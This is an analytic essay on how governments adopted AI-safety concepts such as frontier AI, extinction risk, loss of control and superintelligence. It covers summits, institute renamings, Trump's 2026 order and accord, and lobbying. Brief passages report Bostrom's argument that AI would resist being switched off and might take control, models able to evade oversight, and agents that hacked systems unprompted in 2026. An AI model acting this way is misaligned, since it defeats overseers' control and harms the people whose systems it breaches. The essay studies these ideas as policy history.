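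A threshold set in dollars partly adjusts as computing prices fall. The 2025 bill for New York's RAISE Act, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe it, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million in compute, along with models distilled from them. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and would buy twice as much after 2.1 years if prices keep falling at the same rate. The effective compute threshold would therefore rise without a new decision, but falling prices are not evidence that models have become safer.

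California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess, by 1 January 2027, whether the law's definition of a frontier model still reflects technological developments, the scientific literature and accepted standards.

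## Extinction, loss of control and superintelligence in official speech

The laws that set compute thresholds require reports, tests and risk plans, but politicians have used much stronger language in speeches. In her State of the Union address on 13 September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen recalled a warning from "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" about the "risk of extinction from AI", according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2023).

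In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word warning that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), quoted it in full on 26 October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*.

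Neither leader named the center, but both quoted the sentence in full and credited it to hundreds of experts, so they clearly borrowed it. It is less clear that the sentence affected their decisions.

### What the two leaders proposed

Jacobs's tests include whether a measure makes sense for someone who really holds the belief, and von der Leyen's proposals do badly on this one. EUbusiness (2023) quotes her saying the Commission's "number one priority" was for AI to develop in a "human-centric, transparent and responsible way". That describes the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two years before the statement on extinction.

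She also called for a global panel of scientists, companies and independent experts, modelled on the UN's climate panel (the IPCC). People worried about extinction might well want such a panel, but people who only wanted better advice might want one too. Her other initiative, Newsio (2023) reported, was to give AI start-ups faster access to European supercomputers, which would help European companies catch up but do nothing to prevent extinction.

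Sunak gave the danger more attention. He listed chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and crime first, then said that humanity could lose control of AI completely "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He told his audience not to lose sleep over this and noted that some experts thought it would never happen. He still wanted governments to act, because the consequences would be so serious and the developers themselves were warning about them.

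He then proposed an AI Safety Institute to test new models, an international statement on the risks, and an expert panel, also inspired by the IPCC, to report on the science. He refused to "rush to regulate", partly because he didn't see how to write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand".

These measures fit what Sunak claimed to believe, since it is reasonable to start by studying a risk that is unlikely, severe and poorly understood. But the measures required little sacrifice. Sunak said companies should not be "marking their own homework", yet he proposed no legal power to inspect their models and relied on access they had granted voluntarily. In the same speech he announced £100 million to speed up the use of AI against incurable diseases, as much as the taskforce's whole budget.

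According to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, experts objected that Sunak was still too concerned with speculative catastrophes and not enough with harms that AI was already causing. The institute's original remit did include "social harms like bias and misinformation", but a later government removed these first when it changed the remit.

### How four summits described the danger

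Sunak got his international statement six days later, at Bletchley Park. Governments have since issued texts at three more summits in the series.

| Text | Wording | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from "frontier" AI; "unintended issues of control" | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | "severe risks", including from models able to "evade human oversight" | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China |
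| Paris Statement, February 2025 | "safe, secure and trustworthy"; nothing on frontier models, catastrophe or loss of control | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or the UK |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | "Secure and Trusted AI", one of seven themes | 88 countries and organisations, including the US, the UK and China |

Even the Bletchley Declaration omits "extinction", the word Sunak had just quoted. It uses "catastrophic", which also covers lesser disasters, and "issues of control", which could mean anything from a minor fault to a machine that nobody can stop. The wording probably had to be this vague for both the United States and China to sign.

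Each host chose its own summit theme, so the change in emphasis in the later texts is weak evidence that governments gradually stopped worrying. France's AI Action Summit and India's AI Impact Summit both gave more attention to access and economic benefits. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement partly because it thought the text did too little on national security, so counting the words in that text would wrongly suggest that Britain had lost interest in the danger. Comparing the same government's statements at different times is a better test of whether its beliefs are stable.

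Wording from the non-binding Bletchley declaration entered the text of the EU AI Act within months. The declaration refers to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same 14 words appear in the Act's Recital 110, so the recital's drafters used the declaration as well as the G7 code. The recital has no binding force of its own, but the Code of Practice later made loss of control one of the risks that providers must always assess.

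### Repeal and renaming

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) later described this as eliminating "overreaching and harmful AI policies". The repeal changed the rules as well as the language, because it ended the duty to report large training runs.

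The next changes were mostly in names. In February 2025 the British government, by then under Labour, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments had dropped the word "safety", but the work changed much less:

- *In Britain*, the technology department announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute went on testing models for help with weapons and cyber attacks. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, so it had not given up on loss of control either.
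- *In the United States*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" when he announced the new name. The center would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, concentrating on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also mixes deregulation with concern about AI's risks. The White House's summary describes it as a call to find and remove "onerous regulations", but the plan also told the renamed center to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and recommended investing in research on how to interpret and control AI systems. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order Trump signed in June 2026, attacks the previous administration's "bureaucratic constraints" in its opening paragraph and acknowledges in the next that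 advanced AI creates "new national security considerations".

Concern about weapons and cyber attacks therefore continued after a change of party in both countries, even though "safety" had become an unpopular word in Washington by 2025. In Britain it has lasted through two changes of prime minister, and Andy Burnham was still speaking of "huge risks" from frontier models in November 2026.

This is good evidence that the concern did not depend on Sunak, but it doesn't show that his successors shared his beliefs. An institute with expert staff, a budget and agreements with companies is easier to rename than to close. The people Sunak's government recruited may have kept the work going, much as the Treasury's Keynesians did.

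### What superintelligence meant before 2026

The idea of superintelligence is much older than these institutions. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

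The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "superintelligence" in a 1998 paper and made it famous with a book of that title in 2014. His argument for the danger has three steps:

1. Intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent system need not want anything humans would approve of.
2. Almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources and to avoid being switched off, since it can achieve little without resources and nothing once it is off.
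3. A system much more capable than people, with goals slightly different from theirs, might therefore take control and be impossible to stop.

Each step is disputed. Critics doubt, for example, that real AI systems will pursue fixed goals the way the second step assumes. But both Good and Bostrom treated the problem of control as central to the subject.

Sunak kept this connection, saying that humanity might lose control "through the kind of AI sometimes referred to as 'super intelligence'". He didn't say who used the term, and by 2023 it was so common that he could have got it from somewhere other than Bostrom's book.

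Companies then began using "superintelligence" for something desirable, and by 2026 the word could describe either a product or a threat. In 2025 Meta named its main AI group Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" that would help people reach their own goals. That October, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, collected signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence.

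### Trump's use of the word

The executive order of 29 September 2026 follows the companies' usage. Its statement of purpose, which Hindustan Times reproduces, mentions "limitless opportunities" and the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. The statement mentions no danger, and the order's definition, taken from existing law, doesn't require a system to outperform humans at anything.

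Trump explained the choice differently in person. According to *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, a report by the Indian news agency IANS, he considered "superior" and "supreme" before settling on "super" as "the best word of all" and the simplest. He also compared "artificial intelligence" to "fake news", according to Business Today, so he seems to have disliked the suggestion that the technology wasn't genuine.

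He had an electoral motive as well. Hindustan Times reported that the new name was meant to improve public opinion of AI, and cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. These motives are enough to explain the choice of word. Nothing in the order suggests that its drafters took more from Bostrom than the term, which others had made famous.

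*What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that the order gives private parties no duties and contains no penalty. Trump's science adviser has to draft a legal definition, but the order doesn't require anyone to publish it, and only Congress could adopt it. Trump has gone further in public, writing on 8 October that the White House regarded people who still said "Artificial Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY".

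After the midterm elections in November, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that a binding rule would probably require a full rulemaking and an analysis of its cost to companies. A court might also find that the rule violated the First Amendment by compelling speech. If the SEC succeeded, companies would be legally required to use the term, but the concept behind it would still have no role in the law.

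The renaming will also complicate research on adoption. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already posted a notice that it is updating its communications. A search of federal documents for "super intelligence" will soon return guidance on chatbots and fraud detection, and a graph of the results would show a sudden rise in late 2026 unrelated to fear of losing control. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) warns that federal terminology may diverge from state laws and international standards that still refer to AI. The order also creates a problem for people who want to prohibit superintelligence, because a ban using its definition would cover nearly all AI.

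### The accord, the dialogue and the task force

On the day Trump signed the order, he also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

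The title uses the president's word, but most of the content comes from the debate about frontier AI, and the subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promises four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
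- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

The controls must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, the three areas the Commerce Department assigned to its renamed center in 2025. They must also ensure that models don't hack into systems in ways nobody intended. This is a modest version of the concern about control, and it came after AI companies disclosed that summer that their agents had done this. The word "alignment" is more surprising in a text signed by Trump, because it comes from safety research, which his administration had stopped mentioning in the names of its institutions.

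The accord is therefore a stronger case of adoption than the order, although only the order has legal force. The accord's weakness is that, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, it neither establishes a common auditor nor specifies how to test a model, so each company can choose its own evaluator. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its promises into law. Arnold & Porter add that a company that breaks a public promise could face action for deceptive practices, and that courts may come to treat the promises as the standard of reasonable care, even for companies that didn't sign.

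Other governments have taken up the word "superintelligence" less readily. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and reported that both sides had agreed to the term. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement. The two governments can discuss the same risks under either name, but one party's account of an agreed term isn't enough to show that the other has adopted it.

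In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It has 120 days to produce a report. Clayton is a lawyer who once ran the SEC, and *Who is Jay Clayton?* (Financial Express, 2026) notes that he is not an AI researcher. His vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. None of them is an obvious person to bring in ideas from AI safety research.

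Clayton has described the danger mainly as a race. "The risk of not being first is high," he said in remarks quoted in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. He thinks a country that is ahead can deal with the other risks better. Bostrom reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in his book, because developers who fear losing a race have reason to spend less on safety. Clayton's argument is strong if the main danger is what an adversary would do with a powerful system, but much weaker if the danger is that nobody could control the system, since the winner would then face it first.

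The force's charter is less one-sided than its leader's remarks. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it covers biosecurity, the water supply and several kinds of infrastructure. It also raises the question of whether AI companies should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, questioned whether the force would produce concrete protections or be a public-relations exercise. A recommendation for mandatory notification would be some evidence that the force is more than public relations, since the requirement would burden companies whose cooperation Trump values.

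### Changed beliefs or well-chosen phrases

Politicians might speak of extinction or superintelligence because they have changed their minds about AI, or because the phrase suits an audience. The second explanation is much more convincing for Trump's use of "super intelligence", because he changes its meaning to suit his listeners. In the order it means limitless opportunity, but at an election rally in Arizona in mid-October he warned that the technology needed watching because it might become "too super", according to Kazpravda.kz's *Трамп высказался об использовании термина «сверхинтеллект»* (2026), a Kazakh report based on Russian coverage. Voters who wanted guardrails would have liked to hear that. He may also have meant it, and the accord suggests that he was willing to act on the concern as long as it didn't require regulation.

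Von der Leyen's case is harder to judge because she said so little. In the official transcript, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (von der Leyen, 2023), she opened by reminding Europeans that they would vote in just under 300 days, then discussed Ukraine, enlargement, migration and much else. A striking quotation was a quick way to show that AI mattered, and it committed her to nothing. The global panel, the only proposal that might have followed from the quotation, would have made equal sense without it.

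Sunak is the official most likely to have changed his beliefs. He chose to give a whole speech on the subject, stated the doubts as well as the danger, and proposed institutions that someone with his stated belief would want. Both of the main ones outlived his government, with the expert panel becoming the International AI Safety Report. But he also told his audience that leading the world in safe AI would attract "new jobs and investment" to Britain. Since his belief and his interest both favoured the same policies, his actions can't show which mattered more.

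His wording was also partly meant to reassure. The Royal Society speech contains "extinction" once and "peace of mind" three times. A week later, Sunak opened *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) by again promising people "peace of mind". He might have spoken this way because he was privately alarmed and wanted to avoid a panic, or because he thought the danger remote but wanted credit for dealing with it. His private papers could help show which, but British governments normally keep such records closed for 20 years.

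## Researchers, companies and events as rival explanations of adoption

Sunak's private papers may stay closed until the 2040s, so we have to explain adoption from public evidence. Researchers may have carried the concepts into government when they took jobs there. Companies may have promoted the concepts because doing so was good for business. Events such as the release of ChatGPT may have left governments needing words for a new problem. Governments may also have copied each other. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same text, because one may explain why a government acted when it did and another why it used a particular word.

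### Researchers in government

If researchers brought the concepts with them, policy should have changed after they arrived, and the new texts should contain ideas that officials probably didn't already have. Comparing the dates is enough to rule out some explanations.

| Person | Post | What the dates allow |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny, founding director of CSET | White House, March 2021 to June 2022 | He left 16 months before Biden signed his AI order |
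| Ben Buchanan, also of CSET | White House, recruited by Matheny | He could have influenced the limits on chip exports and later AI policy |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar, AI researcher | UK technology department, from April 2023 | He could have influenced the taskforce's turn to safety and its new name |
| Ian Hogarth, technology investor | Chair of the UK taskforce, from June 2023 | He could have influenced the new name and the summit |
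| Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, co-authors of *Model evaluation for extreme risks* | Advisory board of the taskforce, announced 7 September 2023 | They could have influenced the summit papers, but the new name only if they were already advising |
| Christiano again | US AI Safety Institute, from April 2024 | He could have influenced the institute's tests, but not Biden's order from that post |
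| Bengio, Rajkumar and Markus Anderljung | Chairs or vice-chairs for the EU Code, from September 2024 | They could have influenced the Code, but not the AI Act from those posts |

The EU Code is the strongest case for researchers' influence. Bengio helped write the 2023 list of nine dangerous capabilities and later led one of the groups drafting the Code, which contains eight of the nine. But the European Commission chose the drafters after legislators had put weapons, self-replication and loss of control in the preamble to the Act. The drafters could decide how much weight to give these risks, but they didn't introduce them.

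In his first report for the Frontier AI Taskforce, Hogarth wrote that he had found only one frontier AI researcher, Rajkumar, in a British department of roughly 1,500 civil servants. Rajkumar had paused his PhD to join and, according to Hogarth, had "materially influenced" Britain's investments in AI safety. Hogarth was praising a colleague, so he may have been generous. Most of the other researchers came too late to explain the taskforce's direction. In his second report, Hogarth (2023) wrote that the research team had tripled its capacity by 30 October, after the taskforce changed its name.

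### The reporting on fellows and RAND

Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described how Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI, and his fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

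Critics saw a conflict of interest, because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and his foundation had given OpenAI $30 million. Those named in the article disputed this:

- *Horizon.* Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". It didn't screen applicants for their views on long-term risk or direct them to particular offices.
- *Open Philanthropy.* Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it took no active part in choosing or placing the fellows and had made the OpenAI grant to support safety work. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.
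- *The Senate offices.* Blumenthal's said he made his own decisions. Senator Todd Young's said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking".

Politico also found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it also welcomed ideological diversity.

Lazzaro (2023), writing in Fortune, described the foundation as "covertly wielding influence". That is only partly fair, since Horizon listed its fellows and their biographies on its website. It is harder to establish what the fellows changed. Their jobs gave them access to legislators, but evidence of influence would be a provision that a fellow suggested and that the senator's staff would otherwise have left out, and Politico did not identify one.

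The article gives more specific evidence about RAND, a large research organisation. In April 2023 a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, emailed members of a network of policy groups a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million that month to study the risks of advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. A RAND spokesperson said that the plan was not yet final and that funders could not influence RAND's analysis.

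The email shows that the idea of licensing reached people who could act on it. Its advocates had money, expertise and contacts in both parties, yet Congress never enacted licensing. Access alone is therefore a poor explanation for the measures that governments did adopt.

Biden's order looks like a more successful case. In a letter to Matheny, who by then ran RAND, Senator Ted Cruz claimed that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress on 19 September 2023. Biden signed the order 41 days later. The letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), doesn't list the six recommendations, so readers can't tell whether they were distinctive or widely held. The timing is also ambiguous, because a witness who knew what officials were planning might have recommended it. Cruz was also hostile to the order, which he called a plan to control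 speech.

Matheny had left government by the time of the order. His official biography, RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023), puts his move to RAND in July 2022, and RAND has said he had no role in writing the order. But some of his colleagues stayed in government. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) cited hiring records showing that he had brought in Buchanan from CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Georgetown University paid Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so the foundation wasn't paying for his work. Buchanan replied that he had complied with all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

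### Whether officials chose people who already agreed

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how people in AI safety came to share a set of ideas. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they describe an *epistemic community*, a network of people with common beliefs about what is true and what matters. They trace it to three ideas: effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), existential risk and AI safety. They also identify four ways in which the ideas developed and spread:

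- online community-building, including web forums and career advice;
- forecasts about AI;
- research papers;
- prize competitions.

In a talk abstract from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Ahmed argues that the community's members continue to have a say in debates about AI because they hold jobs across industry, academia and policy organisations. This is a plausible explanation of how the same few names came to appear in British, American and European institutions. But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so they can't show that this one was better organised than, say, researchers who work on algorithmic bias.

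Career advice affects who applies for government jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of 100 qualified applicants already worry about catastrophic risk. If an official picks ten without asking about their views, about six will share that worry. So Horizon's fellows could have leaned one way, as its critics say, even if Zwetsloot is right that Horizon didn't screen for beliefs.

Governments also had few people to choose from. Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that private employers offered AI researchers ten times what he could pay (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Zwetsloot, too, said fellowships filled a gap that permanent staff should fill. People who accept such a pay cut probably care about the subject more than most, so even an official who wanted only technical skill might have hired people who were worried about AI.

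The British evidence suggests that ministers accepted the safety concerns before they brought researchers into government. Sunak gave the taskforce a safety role before he announced Hogarth as its chair, and the technology secretary herself recruited Rajkumar. Hogarth recalled that Sunak told him to recruit researchers quickly so that they could help the government work out "the appropriate guardrails", which implies that Sunak already thought AI posed risks.

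Agreement and persuasion can also go together. After hearing Alstott and others testify in September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney said they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The word "underscored" suggests he was already frightened and the witnesses strengthened his fear.

Officials who rely on the community's research also have trouble checking it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. The sample is tiny and he coded it alone, so the finding is preliminary. If it holds up, an official choosing between experts would have had to rely largely on reputation.

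### What companies gained

Rules that cover only the most advanced models don't apply to most AI products, which suits the companies that sell those products. Such rules could also burden these companies' competitors. If company interest explains adoption, we would expect governments to have chosen the version of each concept that burdened the leading firms least, and those firms to have defended it.

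All the major labs were pushing for some regulation by June 2023, Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*, though it wasn't clear how much or who would bear the burden. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning professor at Cambridge, warned the Lords committee of a "very serious danger of regulatory capture", because big companies had an interest in keeping their models closed. Ben Brooks of Stability AI wanted the government to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy, but he also had a commercial interest, since his company released open models.

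Politico's sources disagreed about whom licences would hurt. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought only a few large companies could comply. Levine replied that the rules would cover only those companies and so would help start-ups. Both can be right about different firms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing and audits cost $10 million a year. A leading company with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.05% of its revenue. A challenger with $100 million in revenue, just above the licensing threshold, would pay 10%, and a start-up below the threshold would pay nothing. The rules would then protect the leading company from the challenger but not from the start-up.

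OpenAI used AI safety vocabulary in its own policy proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026. The proposal sets out a federal law to address "frontier risks", including cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI accepted some real duties for developers, who would submit their most capable models for government tests before release, hire an independent auditor every year and report serious incidents. It also rejected blanket protection from liability.

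The limits in the blueprint are at least as informative:

- The government would test only the most capable systems.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could recommend safeguards but not block a release.
- If the center missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.
- The federal law would override state laws on the same risks.
- Federal agencies could not use frontier systems that had not had a recognised safety evaluation.

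Jacobs's reasoning about sacrifice helps to interpret this list. Leading developers already let the center test their models voluntarily, so mandatory tests would add little burden. A power to stop a release would be a much greater burden, and OpenAI left it out. OpenAI may have had a good reason, since it also wrote that the center first needed staff and expertise, but the blueprint closely fits the company's interests.

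The blueprint also promotes the concept of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI wants the center to make measuring it an urgent priority. The idea goes back at least to Good's 1965 article, so if the phrase appears in a federal bill, only a distinctive definition or measurement would suggest that it came from OpenAI.

Companies' opposition to particular rules is harder to explain this way. OpenAI's blueprint praised state laws such as SB 53 as a model for Congress. But according to the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence, OpenAI had also argued for overriding state AI rules shortly before Trump ordered agencies to challenge "burdensome" state laws in December 2025. According to an opinion piece on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, executives at OpenAI, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz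 funded a campaign group that had raised $140 million to oppose regulation in the 2026 elections. Companies also disagreed with each other. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI urged Congress to require licences, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them because they looked "like picking winners".

Companies may have cared less about whether governments used the concepts than about what followed from them, which would reconcile these facts. Their interests explain fairly well why the rules were narrow and included no power to block releases. They explain less well why loss of control was adopted as a concept, since few firms would choose to suggest that their product might escape its owner. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought that companies and their allies were telling lawmakers to be "scared out of your mind, and only I can help you". That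 could explain the speeches, although researchers had written about loss of control decades before anyone had such a product to sell.

### ChatGPT and the intrusions of 2026

Perhaps none of these people mattered much, because governments would have had to respond to ChatGPT anyway. If so, we would expect officials everywhere to have become interested soon after its release in November 2022 and to have arrived at similar ideas.

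Politicians became interested in language models after ChatGPT was released. The chair of the Lords committee said it was holding its inquiry partly because ChatGPT had brought them to public attention. The British government announced its taskforce within five months of ChatGPT's release. Jean Innes of the Alan Turing Institute told the committee that Britain had taken 12 years to pass a law on embryology after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation in 1978. Ministers would probably not have found £100 million for foundation models in 2023 if nobody outside the field had heard of them.

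British institutions described the same technology in different ways. In September 2023 the taskforce dealt with "frontier AI" and national security. The competition regulator published a review of "foundation models" that month, according to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). The Lords committee chose the term "large language models" and wanted to look at "the here and now". All three had seen ChatGPT, so its release can't explain why only one of them put the most extreme risks first.

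Brooks told the committee that while Britain was setting up its taskforce, France had directed €40 million to open-source development and €500 million to wider innovation in language models. He was arguing for similar spending in Britain, and France may have funded safety work that he didn't mention. Still, his example suggests that a government could respond to ChatGPT by trying to produce more such models.

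The concepts were already in law before the intrusions of 2026. The companies' disclosures that summer about hacking by their agents probably explain the White House accord's promise to prevent such hacking, and may explain when the companies signed it. The disclosures can't explain the accord's call for independent audits of internal controls, because OpenAI had already proposed such audits in its blueprint.

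China's response to the OpenClaw agent gives some idea of what governments would have done about the intrusions if nobody had spent years writing about loss of control. Regulators there treated the agent as a matter of data security. American officials might likewise have treated the intrusions as ordinary hacking and held the developer responsible for the damage. They could have required better security without asking whether a model was aligned with its developer's intentions. The intrusions might still have led officials to that question eventually, since a human hacker's motives don't easily describe an agent that breaks into systems unprompted.

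### Copying between governments

A government may adopt a concept because another government did. The political scientists Charles Shipan and Craig Volden, who studied smoking restrictions in American cities, distinguish four mechanisms. In *learning*, officials look at how a policy worked elsewhere. In *competition*, they respond to the policy's economic effects on them, such as losing business to a neighbour. In *imitation*, they copy another government because they want to be like it. In *coercion*, someone with power over them imposes the policy or penalises refusal.

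California and New York are the clearest case of copying, because their laws have nearly identical text. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only three months after Newsom signed SB 53, so New York could hardly have learned how well California's law worked, though it could have learned that such a law was politically possible. Competition is also a plausible explanation, because companies can complain about extra costs if a state uses its own definitions, and matching California's text removes that complaint.

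Sunak was competing for status as well as investment. In his June 2023 *PM London Tech Week speech*, he said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation (Sunak, 2023). A prime minister who wants to lead has a reason to adopt a distinctive concept before other governments do. This may help to explain Britain's early use of "frontier AI", which copying other governments can't explain because few of them were using the term.

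Imitation is harder to demonstrate. The United States gave its AI Safety Institute the same name as Britain's, perhaps because American officials admired the British one. But the two governments also faced the same companies and drew on some of the same researchers, including Christiano, and sharing an adviser can make it look as if one government copied the other.

Coercion has mostly worked against the concepts in the United States. Trump's December 2025 order pressured states not to regulate, and OpenAI's plan to override state laws would stop states from adopting more rules of this kind. OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism" because Congress would first copy the content of the state laws. The concepts would then spread to the federal government but stop spreading between states.

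Even when one government certainly copied a concept from another, that doesn't explain why the first government adopted it. If New York copied California, New York's adoption may not have required advocates, but California's may have. Britain was among the first governments to adopt the term "frontier AI".

### Why the taskforce changed its name

The British taskforce is a good case for testing these explanations because its members described their work in public as they did it. The department decided to put the risks of advanced AI first and to use the word "frontier", and these two choices may have different causes.

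The test of origin separates these explanations. GovAI's white paper came out nine weeks before the department announced the new name. But in a speech on 12 June, more than three weeks before the white paper, Sunak had already promised that the taskforce would do "cutting edge safety research" and called Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic "the frontier labs". The published paper therefore can't be the source of the taskforce's interest in safety, although its authors may have talked to officials earlier. It could still be the source of "frontier AI" as a name for a class of models, because Sunak had used "frontier" for companies and for technology in general.

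The idea easily passes the transmission test, but there were so many routes that almost any idea common among AI researchers that year would pass too. Hogarth told the Lords that "people inside the frontier community" had started to point to cyber and biological risks, and that people he did not name were giving briefings on national security. The "frontier community" could include company staff, independent researchers or both.

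The ministerial statement contains a more useful clue. On 4 September, three days before the renaming, the government published five objectives for the AI Safety Summit. The first three were about "frontier AI", so the summit's planners had already settled on the term. The department also made Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board to "unite" the two projects. The simplest explanation for the new name is that officials wanted the taskforce to match the summit. That doesn't explain who first suggested the term to the summit's planners.

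Rajkumar is the most likely person to have brought the researchers' ideas into government, since he was in the department before Sunak's speech. Hogarth took up his post before the renaming but after Sunak had set the direction. Lawrence, also a machine learning expert, had led a group that suggested projects for the taskforce on the department's behalf. He told the Lords that the group had no defence proposal and that it had worked with teams such as government call centres. Ministers could therefore have followed different experts. They didn't, which suggests that the researchers' ideas mattered, but also that ministers chose which researchers to listen to.

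The taskforce's work is consistent with a sincere belief in the danger. Hogarth recruited people who could test models, and his advisory board included AI researchers and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Baroness Harding objected that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth answered that he was 11 weeks into the job and would add members, and that he was dealing with the security risks first because delay could do so much harm. He also made a real sacrifice by taking the post unpaid and selling shares in AI companies to avoid a conflict of interest. The government gave up much less. It already had the money, and although it postponed work on public services, it imposed no duty on the companies.

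Most likely, ministers came to believe in the danger by June, gave the taskforce a safety role, and later changed its name to fit that role and the summit. The minister responsible gave much the same account in September, saying the new name was "explicitly acknowledging its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI". GovAI probably influenced how the name was explained, but the priorities would probably have changed without it. Warnings from the wider group of researchers and company leaders may well have been necessary. Sunak gave these warnings as the reason for acting when he said that "the very pioneers of AI" were worried about extreme risks. But he said so in a speech, and he could have been citing them to justify a decision he had already made.

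To show that advocacy was necessary, a researcher would need evidence that officials had a different plan, that nobody else was giving them the same warning, and that they changed the plan after hearing from the advocates. Several sets of records could help:

- *Advice to ministers before 12 June 2023.* If the early plans for the taskforce were mostly about public services, and safety research appeared only after a meeting with researchers or company leaders, advocacy would look much more important.
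- *Security assessments from the same months.* If intelligence agencies had already warned ministers about AI and biological or cyber attacks, ministers could have reached the same policy without the advocates.
- *Drafts of the summit's objectives and messages about the taskforce's name.* These could show who proposed "frontier AI" and which other names officials considered.
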